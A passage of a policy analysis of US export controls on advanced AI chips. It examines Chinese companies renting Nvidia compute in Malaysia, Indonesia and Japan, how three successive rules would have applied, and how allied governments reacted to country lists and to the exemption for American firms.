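The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka, in Japan, a close American ally. Tencent used the chips through Datasection, a Japanese company, under a contract arranged through a third party. By the remote access rule's measure, that would be about 45 times the threshold for a license. The report, which relies partly on unnamed sources, describes an ordinary commercial rental, not a secret one. The diffusion rule put Japan in its top tier, and the remote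 access rule leaves it off the list of risky destinations.

Smuggling cases, by contrast, concern where the hardware went. Prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. At eight chips per server, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the current administration. Checking cloud customers would not have stopped these defendants if the machines never served any.

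### How much capacity Chinese companies use abroad

No reliable total seems to exist for how much computing is rented through countries with lighter checks. Cloud providers rarely publish their customers' names, and governments didn't require them to report large rentals. The available figures measure several different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| $13.3 billion | Megaspeed's recorded deals in 2024 and 2025 | Includes deposits and loans, so the same machines may appear more than once |
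| $3.6 billion | Deposits from Alibaba's unit | Refundable, so not the same as spending |
| 15,000 chips | Datasection's chips, with Tencent as the reported user | Partly from unnamed sources |
| 2,300 chips | INF Tech's planned use in Indonesia | One customer |
| 1.5 gigawatts | Restricted Nvidia chips inside China, as Nanos and colleagues estimate | Measures diversion, not rental |

Megaspeed's accounts allow a rough check. If all of its 2024 revenue came from renting chips at $2 an hour, the price assumed earlier, then:

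$294 million ÷ ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 16,800 chips rented for the whole year

Its $3 billion of assets would pay for about 75,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each, including servers and cabling. The gap could mean that most of the chips arrived late in the year, that many sat idle, or that they weren't where they were supposed to be. Some of the assets may also be cash or unfinished buildings, and some of the revenue may not come from rentals. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that one company was renting out well over 758 H100s, the number at which BIS now requires a license.

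Adding up the reported cases would give a misleading total. Journalists found the large, unusual deals but would have missed ordinary ones, such as a Chinese retailer renting 200 chips in Frankfurt to serve European shoppers. The total would also include chips that were ordered but never delivered. It is fair to conclude that Chinese companies have had access to tens of thousands of advanced chips abroad, but nobody outside those companies can say whether the number is closer to 50,000 or 500,000.

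### What each rule would have caught

The 2024 customer-identification proposal would have caught almost none of this, because it covered American cloud providers and the foreign companies that resell their services. Megaspeed, Indosat and Datasection ran their own machines, so they fell into neither group. Even if all of one country's providers apply the same checks, a customer can still go to a provider in another country.

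The AI diffusion rule would have caught more of it, though only from May 2025, when much of Megaspeed's hardware had already arrived. The $804 million order shows the scale. At an assumed $4 million for a rack of 72 chips:

($804 million ÷ $4 million) × 72 ≈ 14,500 GB300s

By CSIS's figures, a middle-tier country's ordinary allowance for three years was about 13,000 chips. Either BIS would have examined an order of this size, or Megaspeed would have had to pass the vetting for data center operators and hand over its customer list. But the rule would have let an approved operator rent chips to Alibaba for running finished models. The rule would have been even weaker in Japan, where Datasection could have bought any number of chips if its parent was also based in a top-tier country. Its only relevant promise would have been not to train the most advanced unpublished models for a company like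 Tencent.

The remote access rule would have required a license for the rentals to Alibaba, INF Tech and Tencent, assuming each rental exceeded the threshold and the provider knew who the customer was. It is the only one of the three rules that applies equally to a Chinese customer renting in Osaka or Johor.

| Conduct | 2024 proposal | AI diffusion rule | Remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open rental from a Malaysian or Indonesian company | Not covered | Limits on chips, but running models allowed | License above the threshold |
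| Open rental from a Japanese company | Not covered | Some training barred | License above the threshold |
| Landlord with a hidden Chinese parent | Not covered | Caught if BIS found the parent when reviewing an order | Same, but with review of all orders only in listed destinations |
| Chips shipped on to China | Not covered | Caps and stock reports | License review in listed destinations |

The last two rows are difficult for every approach. A false answer about ownership defeats both a country list and a tier system, and rules about customers do nothing about chips that have been removed from the data center. If the worst allegations against Megaspeed are true, its case belongs in those rows.

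### Why the business moves

Data centers need chips, electricity, land and paying customers. When the United States cut off chip sales to China, Chinese companies still wanted computing power and could pay for it, so it made sense to put the chips in a third country and rent them to those companies. Malaysia is close to Singapore's network cables and has more room to build than Singapore does. A data center landlord there could borrow against a long contract with Alibaba as easily as one with Microsoft.

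Publishing the list of destinations that need a license makes it easier for a company to find a site where none is needed. AsiaOne says Chinese firms have set up offices in Singapore in recent years, partly to reduce the risks of tension between China and the United States. This practice is known as "Singapore-washing".

A Chinese company may have machines in Malaysia for reasons other than avoiding checks. Lazada's shoppers, for example, are in Southeast Asia, and serving them from nearby is faster. If business moved when the checks changed and other conditions stayed the same, that would be evidence that the checks caused the choice of location.

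The evidence for that is weak. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed stopped ordering from Nvidia once Malaysian and Singaporean officials began cracking down on smuggling in the summer of 2025, which suggests it was reacting to tighter checks. But according to the joint statement, published a year later, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, which is a simpler explanation.

A customer can switch to a provider with spare chips within days, but a new data center takes a year or more to build and needs a large supply of power. Any shift of customers to countries off the list should therefore appear first in existing data centers, especially in the Gulf, India and Japan, and only later in new ones.

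### Four ways to follow the customer

The customer control in the remote access rule is the best answer to open rental because it applies based on the customer's ultimate parent, in any foreign country. But it works only if landlords identify the parent. The arrangement with Alibaba suggests the rule would work better if BIS also asked who had financed the machines or reserved most of their capacity. A landlord then couldn't treat a customer with a $3.6 billion deposit as an ordinary customer.

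Adding destinations to a watch list addresses problems that the customer control leaves unsolved. An exporter must apply to BIS before sending chips to Singapore, which lets BIS ask why a company with one modest office wants thousands of them. The same order for the Philippines wouldn't get that scrutiny, which gives a front company, but not an honest renter, a reason to move there.

BIS can add countries, but the decision is partly political. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore several times until his department was criticized. A list that takes two years to catch up with a boom will mostly cover countries where chips went in the past. Stan also reports that BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new license rules, which may persuade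 some governments to act before they are listed.

The exemption for American companies will probably shift business toward them within the five destination countries. Garekar expects a two-tier market in Singapore, with strict licensing for local operators and an easier path for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. This would hurt local firms, but it could make routing less common, because a few large American providers are easier to supervise than dozens of new providers.

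A chip maker could also require a data center by contract to identify its large customers and pass the same duty to anyone who rents the chips onward, much as the 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Some of this already happens for hardware. Nvidia asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to audit Southeast Asian customers and confirm that the customers still had their machines, according to a report cited by Fortune (2025).

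Nvidia's checks at Megaspeed seem to have turned up a discrepancy, but only after the chips had arrived. A seller's influence depends on the customer wanting more chips, so it is strongest over a growing company and disappears once the company has what it needs. Sellers also profit from not checking too closely. According to a letter to the Commerce Department published by the Senate Banking Committee, "self-blinding" doesn't protect a company such as Nvidia from liability under BIS guidance and can count against it in an enforcement case.

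Common standards among host countries would be the most direct way to keep customers from moving to countries with lighter checks. If only Malaysia makes cloud providers investigate who owns their customers, some customers will go to Thailand, and Malaysia will lose their business without reducing the total amount they rent. If Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore all require it, customers gain nothing by moving among them. Each government would still be tempted to enforce the standard a little less strictly than its neighbors, so they would need to inspect one another's enforcement, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do with rules for banks.

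The larger obstacle is that the host countries don't necessarily share the American goal. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it prosecutes fraud and other breaches of its own law. Its case over possibly false declarations about servers fits that policy, since the minister responsible said it began with an anonymous tip and wasn't directly tied to American controls. Malaysia went somewhat further in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. The permit can help stop chips from leaving Malaysia, but it has no effect on Chinese customers who use them there.

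Host governments might accept ownership checks in exchange for easier access to chips. Stan reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has been asking American officials how to "facilitate trusted access". An agreement could let Singaporean operators avoid individual licenses if Singapore verified their large customers and shared the results. The diffusion rule offered something similar through government assurances.

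### The first weeks of the new rule

By December 5, 2026, the remote access rule had been in force for only 16 days, and providers already serving Chinese companies had until February to obtain licenses. A Chinese customer in Malaysia therefore had little reason to leave at once. There was no well-documented public case of one moving to an unlisted country because of the rule.

Governments reacted faster than customers. Within hours, Singapore said it was studying the rule and talking to affected companies. Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use the country as a "conduit" around American controls. CNA reported that Malaysia advised its data centers to cut links with firms on American blacklists.

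The Entity List additions leave some room for Megaspeed's business to continue under other names. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports, citing Megaspeed's 2024 accounts, that the company owned seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. BIS listed seven companies, but one is Megaspeed itself, one is its parent and one belongs to Alibaba, so at most four can be its subsidiaries. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the unlisted subsidiaries don't automatically face the same restrictions.

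The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm* reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped lead SkyVault AI, a new data center company whose American entity SoftBank bought earlier in 2026. Changing employers is not evidence of wrongdoing, and a rule that treated it that way would punish anyone who had worked in the region's data centers. A better early warning for BIS would be a company with little money of its own ordering thousands of chips, as Megaspeed did for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia.

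## What country lists cost with allies

American agents can inspect a data center in Malaysia only if Malaysia lets them in. They also rely on foreign police, customs officers and company registers for much of what they know about chips abroad, so offending other governments could make the controls harder to enforce. Governments have protested against American country lists, but it is much harder to show that a list changed what they bought or built, or how much they helped American investigators.

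### A single market in two tiers

BIS divided the European Union when it issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025. Companies in ten member states could buy any number of chips, while those in the other 17 faced limits.

| Tier | EU members |
|---|---|
| Top (10) | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Middle (17) | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

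About 130 million of the EU's 450 million people lived in the middle-tier countries. The European Commission objected the same day. In a joint statement, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already complained to the Biden administration and hoped to settle the matter with the next one.

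The split also fitted badly with EU law. Goods move freely between member states, so a German company can normally send servers to its branch in Warsaw without permission. American law would have treated that shipment as a reexport to the middle tier, which needed a license or an exception. EU geo-blocking rules also generally forbid cloud providers to turn away a business because of the member state it is based in. But a provider in Frankfurt that had bought chips under the top-tier exception had promised not to train the most advanced unpublished models for a Polish company. This promise would rarely have conflicted with the geo-blocking rules, because they don't cover individually negotiated contracts, and a customer with a training run that large would almost certainly negotiate one.

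Poland had particular reason to feel slighted, since it spent a larger share of its economy on defense than any other NATO member. Its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, protested publicly and pressed for a common European response. Switzerland raised the matter with American officials. India mostly negotiated, and in February 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India. The Israeli government's position is less well documented, but the country had an obvious grievance because it hosts Nvidia's largest development center outside the United States.

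The caps would not have hurt all these countries immediately. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has about 10,800 Nvidia chips, and India was assembling about 18,700 AI processors for a national program. Either project would have fit within the ordinary country allowance of about 50,000 H100s. The ranking was a bigger problem for private companies planning much larger data centers and for governments unsure what they would be allowed to buy in five years.

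### Why Commerce dropped the diffusion rule

When Commerce abandoned the diffusion rule on May 13, 2025, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Morrison Foerster also reports protests from industry and American allies.

These pressures are hard to separate because companies made the diplomatic argument too. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February that middle-tier countries would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, by which he meant China. In April seven Republican senators made a similar argument to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

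Commerce's actions suggest that business mattered more than offended allies. If allies had been the main problem, BIS could have moved Poland, Switzerland and a few others to the top tier and kept the rest of the rule. Instead it dropped everything, including the security standards and reporting duties that mainly troubled companies. Commerce also announced the decision while Trump was in Saudi Arabia, where Nvidia was announcing a sale of 18,000 of its newest chips to Humain, a state-owned company. That sale was diplomacy as well as business, but it had little to do with Poland's complaints.

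Eighteen months later, the same administration put five partners on a new list without the usual consultation, so the diplomatic objection can't have been a firm principle. Officials haven't explained publicly how they weighed the complaints, so this reading is based on what they did.

### Singapore's request for "trusted access"

Singapore's digital ministry and its energy and trade ministry responded to the November 2026 rule with a joint statement. According to Garekar, they said they were talking to American officials about how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". They didn't publicly dispute BIS's judgment that chips sent to Singapore run a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

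In their statement, the ministries say they do not condone companies that use their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. But they promise action only against companies that break Singapore's laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, made the same distinction. Stan quotes her as saying that firms which "also violate our laws" could be certain of an investigation. Neither statement changes Singapore's policy of not enforcing other countries' unilateral export controls.

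Nobody has defined "trusted access". It could mean the kind of bargain suggested earlier, in which Singapore does the checking, or just faster licenses for a few vetted Singaporean companies. The ministries also want continued access for "legitimate companies operating here", which would cover Japanese or German companies in Singapore as well as local ones.

Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Teo still saw a strong basis for cooperation with Washington and didn't want people to judge the relationship by one dispute. But Singapore's home affairs ministry says the Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. American officials who want more help from Singapore's police may first have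 to respond to those requests.

### Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and China

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that the country's data centers should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, his ministry had Malaysia's investment agency tell data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

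That instruction could cost Malaysian businesses money. The conglomerate YTL, for example, would lose a tenant if it followed the advice. Speedmatrix, one of the seven, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit to this cooperation on December 1, accepting an American condition on American companies in Malaysia but rejecting anything similar for companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He had already told Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

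The condition Anwar described covers chips that American companies make in Malaysia and may export only to the United States, whereas BIS's remote access rule concerns chips that go into Malaysian data centers. He seems to have been describing wider trade negotiations, so his acceptance doesn't commit Malaysia to checking who rents computing power there. He more clearly refused to stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia or making chips there for their own market. That could bring Malaysia into conflict with BIS's stricter rules for companies in chip packaging, a large industry there.

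Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking businesses how it would affect their operations and investment, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Earlier in 2026, before BIS listed the country, Indonesian officials had cooperated with the FBI by raiding a Megaspeed subsidiary as part of an inquiry the bureau had requested.

Thailand gave the friendliest answer. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the government was "prepared" for the rule, did not want Thailand to be a transshipment hub and would scrutinize data centers more closely. This stated intent is hard to assess until Thailand carries out inspections.

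Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list (Lucas, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco*, 2026). Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reports that the Brazilian government was assessing the effects. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticizes BIS for never explaining why Brazil is listed, and suggests that the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center. If so, BIS listed all of Brazil because of one customer, although it had just written a separate control aimed at customers.

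A listing can also affect the Brazilian government's own purchases. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, warns that the license requirement could apply to a supercomputer that the federal government wants to buy, and to private data centers encouraged by Redata, a government investment program. US officials would then decide whether a friendly government could buy the supercomputer.

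China is a different case because the controls are aimed at its companies. Its commerce ministry condemned the diffusion rule in January 2025 for interfering with other countries' trade. After the Affiliates Rule took effect in 2025, China went further and announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended them under the same truce that put the Affiliates Rule on hold. China might retaliate similarly against the remote access rule, particularly if BIS starts refusing licenses in February. It could also pressure the host countries, which have Chinese investment to lose.

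### The exemption for American companies

The five governments also have a commercial complaint, because American-owned companies are exempt from the license requirement for their countries and local companies aren't.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and an American one are competing to serve a bank in Kuala Lumpur. The American company can promise a delivery date, while the Malaysian company can only say that it has applied to BIS. If its license takes three months and its building is ready, an order of 5,000 chips would cost it up to this much in delayed rent, at the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip-hour:

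5,000 chips × $2 × 2,190 hours ≈ $22 million

The bank might choose the American company even if the license were certain to arrive. Lenders may reason the same way, which would raise the local company's borrowing costs.

The security argument for the exemption is that American authorities can fine an American parent company, demand its records and prosecute its managers, whereas a Malaysian company with no American business mainly risks losing future chips. American companies also still need a license to serve large Chinese customers. But an operator's nationality is weak evidence of its conduct, and the exemption covers a year-old American start-up but not Singapore's main telecommunications company.

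The exemption also leaves out companies from close allies. NTT, a Japanese group with data centers in Malaysia, would need a license for chips that Amazon could receive there without one. Although Japan isn't on the list, its companies are at a disadvantage in the five listed countries. BIS could have exempted companies based in countries with export controls similar to its own, as it does in some other chip rules.

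That omission makes the charge of favoritism harder to dismiss. The Bureau of Industry and Security also says in its press release that the United States is committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". Local customers might not mind, since they could still rent advanced chips from an American provider. The main losers would be the companies that Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil hoped would become providers themselves. Garekar thinks the rule could create strategic tension for American technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia. Wen (2026) notes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that part of the region's appeal was its willingness to do business with both Washington and Beijing.

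### Penalties for tolerating evasion

The Bureau of Industry and Security says Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. It says these countries could face import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips, or a lower status in the American export-control system. The bureau may also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

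A new license requirement would put a country in the same position as the current five. Moving a country to a lower BIS group could affect trade well beyond AI, because these groups also determine which other sensitive goods companies there can receive without individual licenses. Import restrictions would be the least targeted penalty. They could hurt an unrelated business, such as a Thai furniture factory, because a data center in Bangkok had rented chips to the wrong customer.

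"Tolerate" could describe a government that knows about illegal rentals and ignores them, or one that has too few inspectors to find them. The second kind of government needs training and information from the United States, which a threat won't provide.

There is some evidence that pressure works. Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips within two weeks of press reports that Washington was planning chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and it issued advice about the blacklisted companies as soon as BIS had named them. Malaysia can't easily ignore Washington. Mustaffa reports that the United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of the year, with about RM60 billion, compared with about RM38 billion from China.

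But Malaysia was on the list 16 months after it introduced the permits. In its summary of the rule, BIS explains how the Commerce Secretary can add a country, but not what a listed country could do to be removed. Governments that see cooperation go unrewarded may do just enough to avoid the next penalty. For instance, they might close a smuggling route that American investigators had already found but not look for others.

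### Protest and measurable cost

A country list could harm the United States in at least four concrete ways. Foreign buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers, governments could spend public money on their own clouds, projects could be delayed, and police abroad could become less helpful. The evidence for these effects varies widely.

The best-known case of a country turning to Chinese chips is ambiguous. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. Commerce had already abandoned the diffusion rule, so its caps do not obviously explain the plan. Supply also limited how far buyers could switch. The head of BIS told Congress in June that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that he expected most or all of them to go to customers in China. No public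 figures show how many orders moved from American to Chinese suppliers because of either list.

The diffusion rule's chip caps may have strengthened the argument for Europe's investment in its own computing without being the reason for it. In February 2025, a month after the rule, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed twice the country's ordinary allowance under the rule. But the Commission wanted to catch up with American and Chinese developers in any case, and a gigafactory would probably buy American chips.

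There is more evidence of delay, mostly from Malaysia. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion). *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers in the country had stopped. That was on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so lenders were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to controls they expected.

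A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and the source also said that some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, accepting a possible penalty if the demand never came. Some of that capacity might therefore never have been built, regardless of the rules. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, described a milder change, in which investors were avoiding projects that relied on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply.

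If a data center in Johor was going to rent most of its chips to Alibaba and loses its financing, the delay is what BIS wanted. The rule strains relations when it also stalls projects for Malaysian, Japanese or American customers, and nobody has published a count of those.

So far there is no clear sign that country lists have reduced other governments' help with enforcement. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand have all offered more help, and Singapore's investigations continue. Refusals are hard to observe, though, because a government that resents a list can stall without announcing it, for example by taking six months to answer a request that used to take six weeks.

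### What lists can win

Supporters of lists reply that some friction is useful, because a government that wants more chips has a reason to bargain. The best example is the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the United States began requiring licenses to export advanced chips there, and the Emirati AI company G42 then said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by assurances to both governments.

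This supports license requirements more than it supports public rankings. American officials were bargaining with one company and its government, and each side knew what the other wanted. The diffusion rule offered every middle-tier government a deal at once, on vague terms, and Commerce dropped it before anyone could test the offer. The new list has only five countries, so Washington could negotiate with each of them. Whether those talks produce agreements depends on whether American officials will state their terms.

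### Uniform checks and European privacy law

Treating everyone alike avoids ranking governments but burdens their citizens. Under the 2024 customer-identification proposal, an American provider would have had to verify a student in Lyon who rented one small server.

Those checks would raise difficulties under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company may process personal data to comply with EU or member-state law, but an American regulation doesn't count. The provider would need another ground, probably its "legitimate interests" in obeying American law, and would have to show that it collected only the data it needed and kept it only as long as necessary. It would have difficulty defending keeping two years of login records for an honest customer who has closed an account.

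The GDPR also restricts what a provider can hand over. A foreign authority's order to disclose personal data is normally enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. If Commerce demanded a French customer's records, the provider could face a penalty in the US for refusing or in the EU for complying.

These problems can be solved, since European banks already identify their clients' owners routinely under European law. The EU could impose similar duties on cloud providers, or it could agree with the United States on what providers may collect and share. Uniform treatment would then also require a negotiation, but it is easier to agree on procedures than on which European countries deserve trust.

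A short country list still raises the privacy problem, though it would send far fewer people's details abroad than a uniform rule would. An operator in Norway, which also applies the GDPR, may have to trace the owners of a Chinese customer and name them in a license application to Washington.

Of the three approaches, tiers probably lost the most goodwill for what they achieved. BIS told about 150 governments that they weren't fully trusted, gave them no reasons, and got nothing in return because the rule was never enforced. Uniform checks wouldn't insult any government, but they would inconvenience far more people and bring complaints from privacy regulators.

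The remote access rule's customer control is easier for allies to accept because it doesn't name any of them, but it still requires allied companies to ask the US government for permission to rent out machines they already own. Datasection, the Japanese company reported to serve Tencent, could be an early test of how the Japanese government views that requirement.

Most of the visible friction since November comes from the list of five countries and the exemption for American companies. BIS could change both without weakening the customer control. It could extend the exemption to companies from countries with comparable export controls, so that NTT and Amazon would be treated alike in Malaysia. It could also tell each of the five countries how to get off the list, which would give Singapore's ministers specific terms to negotiate.
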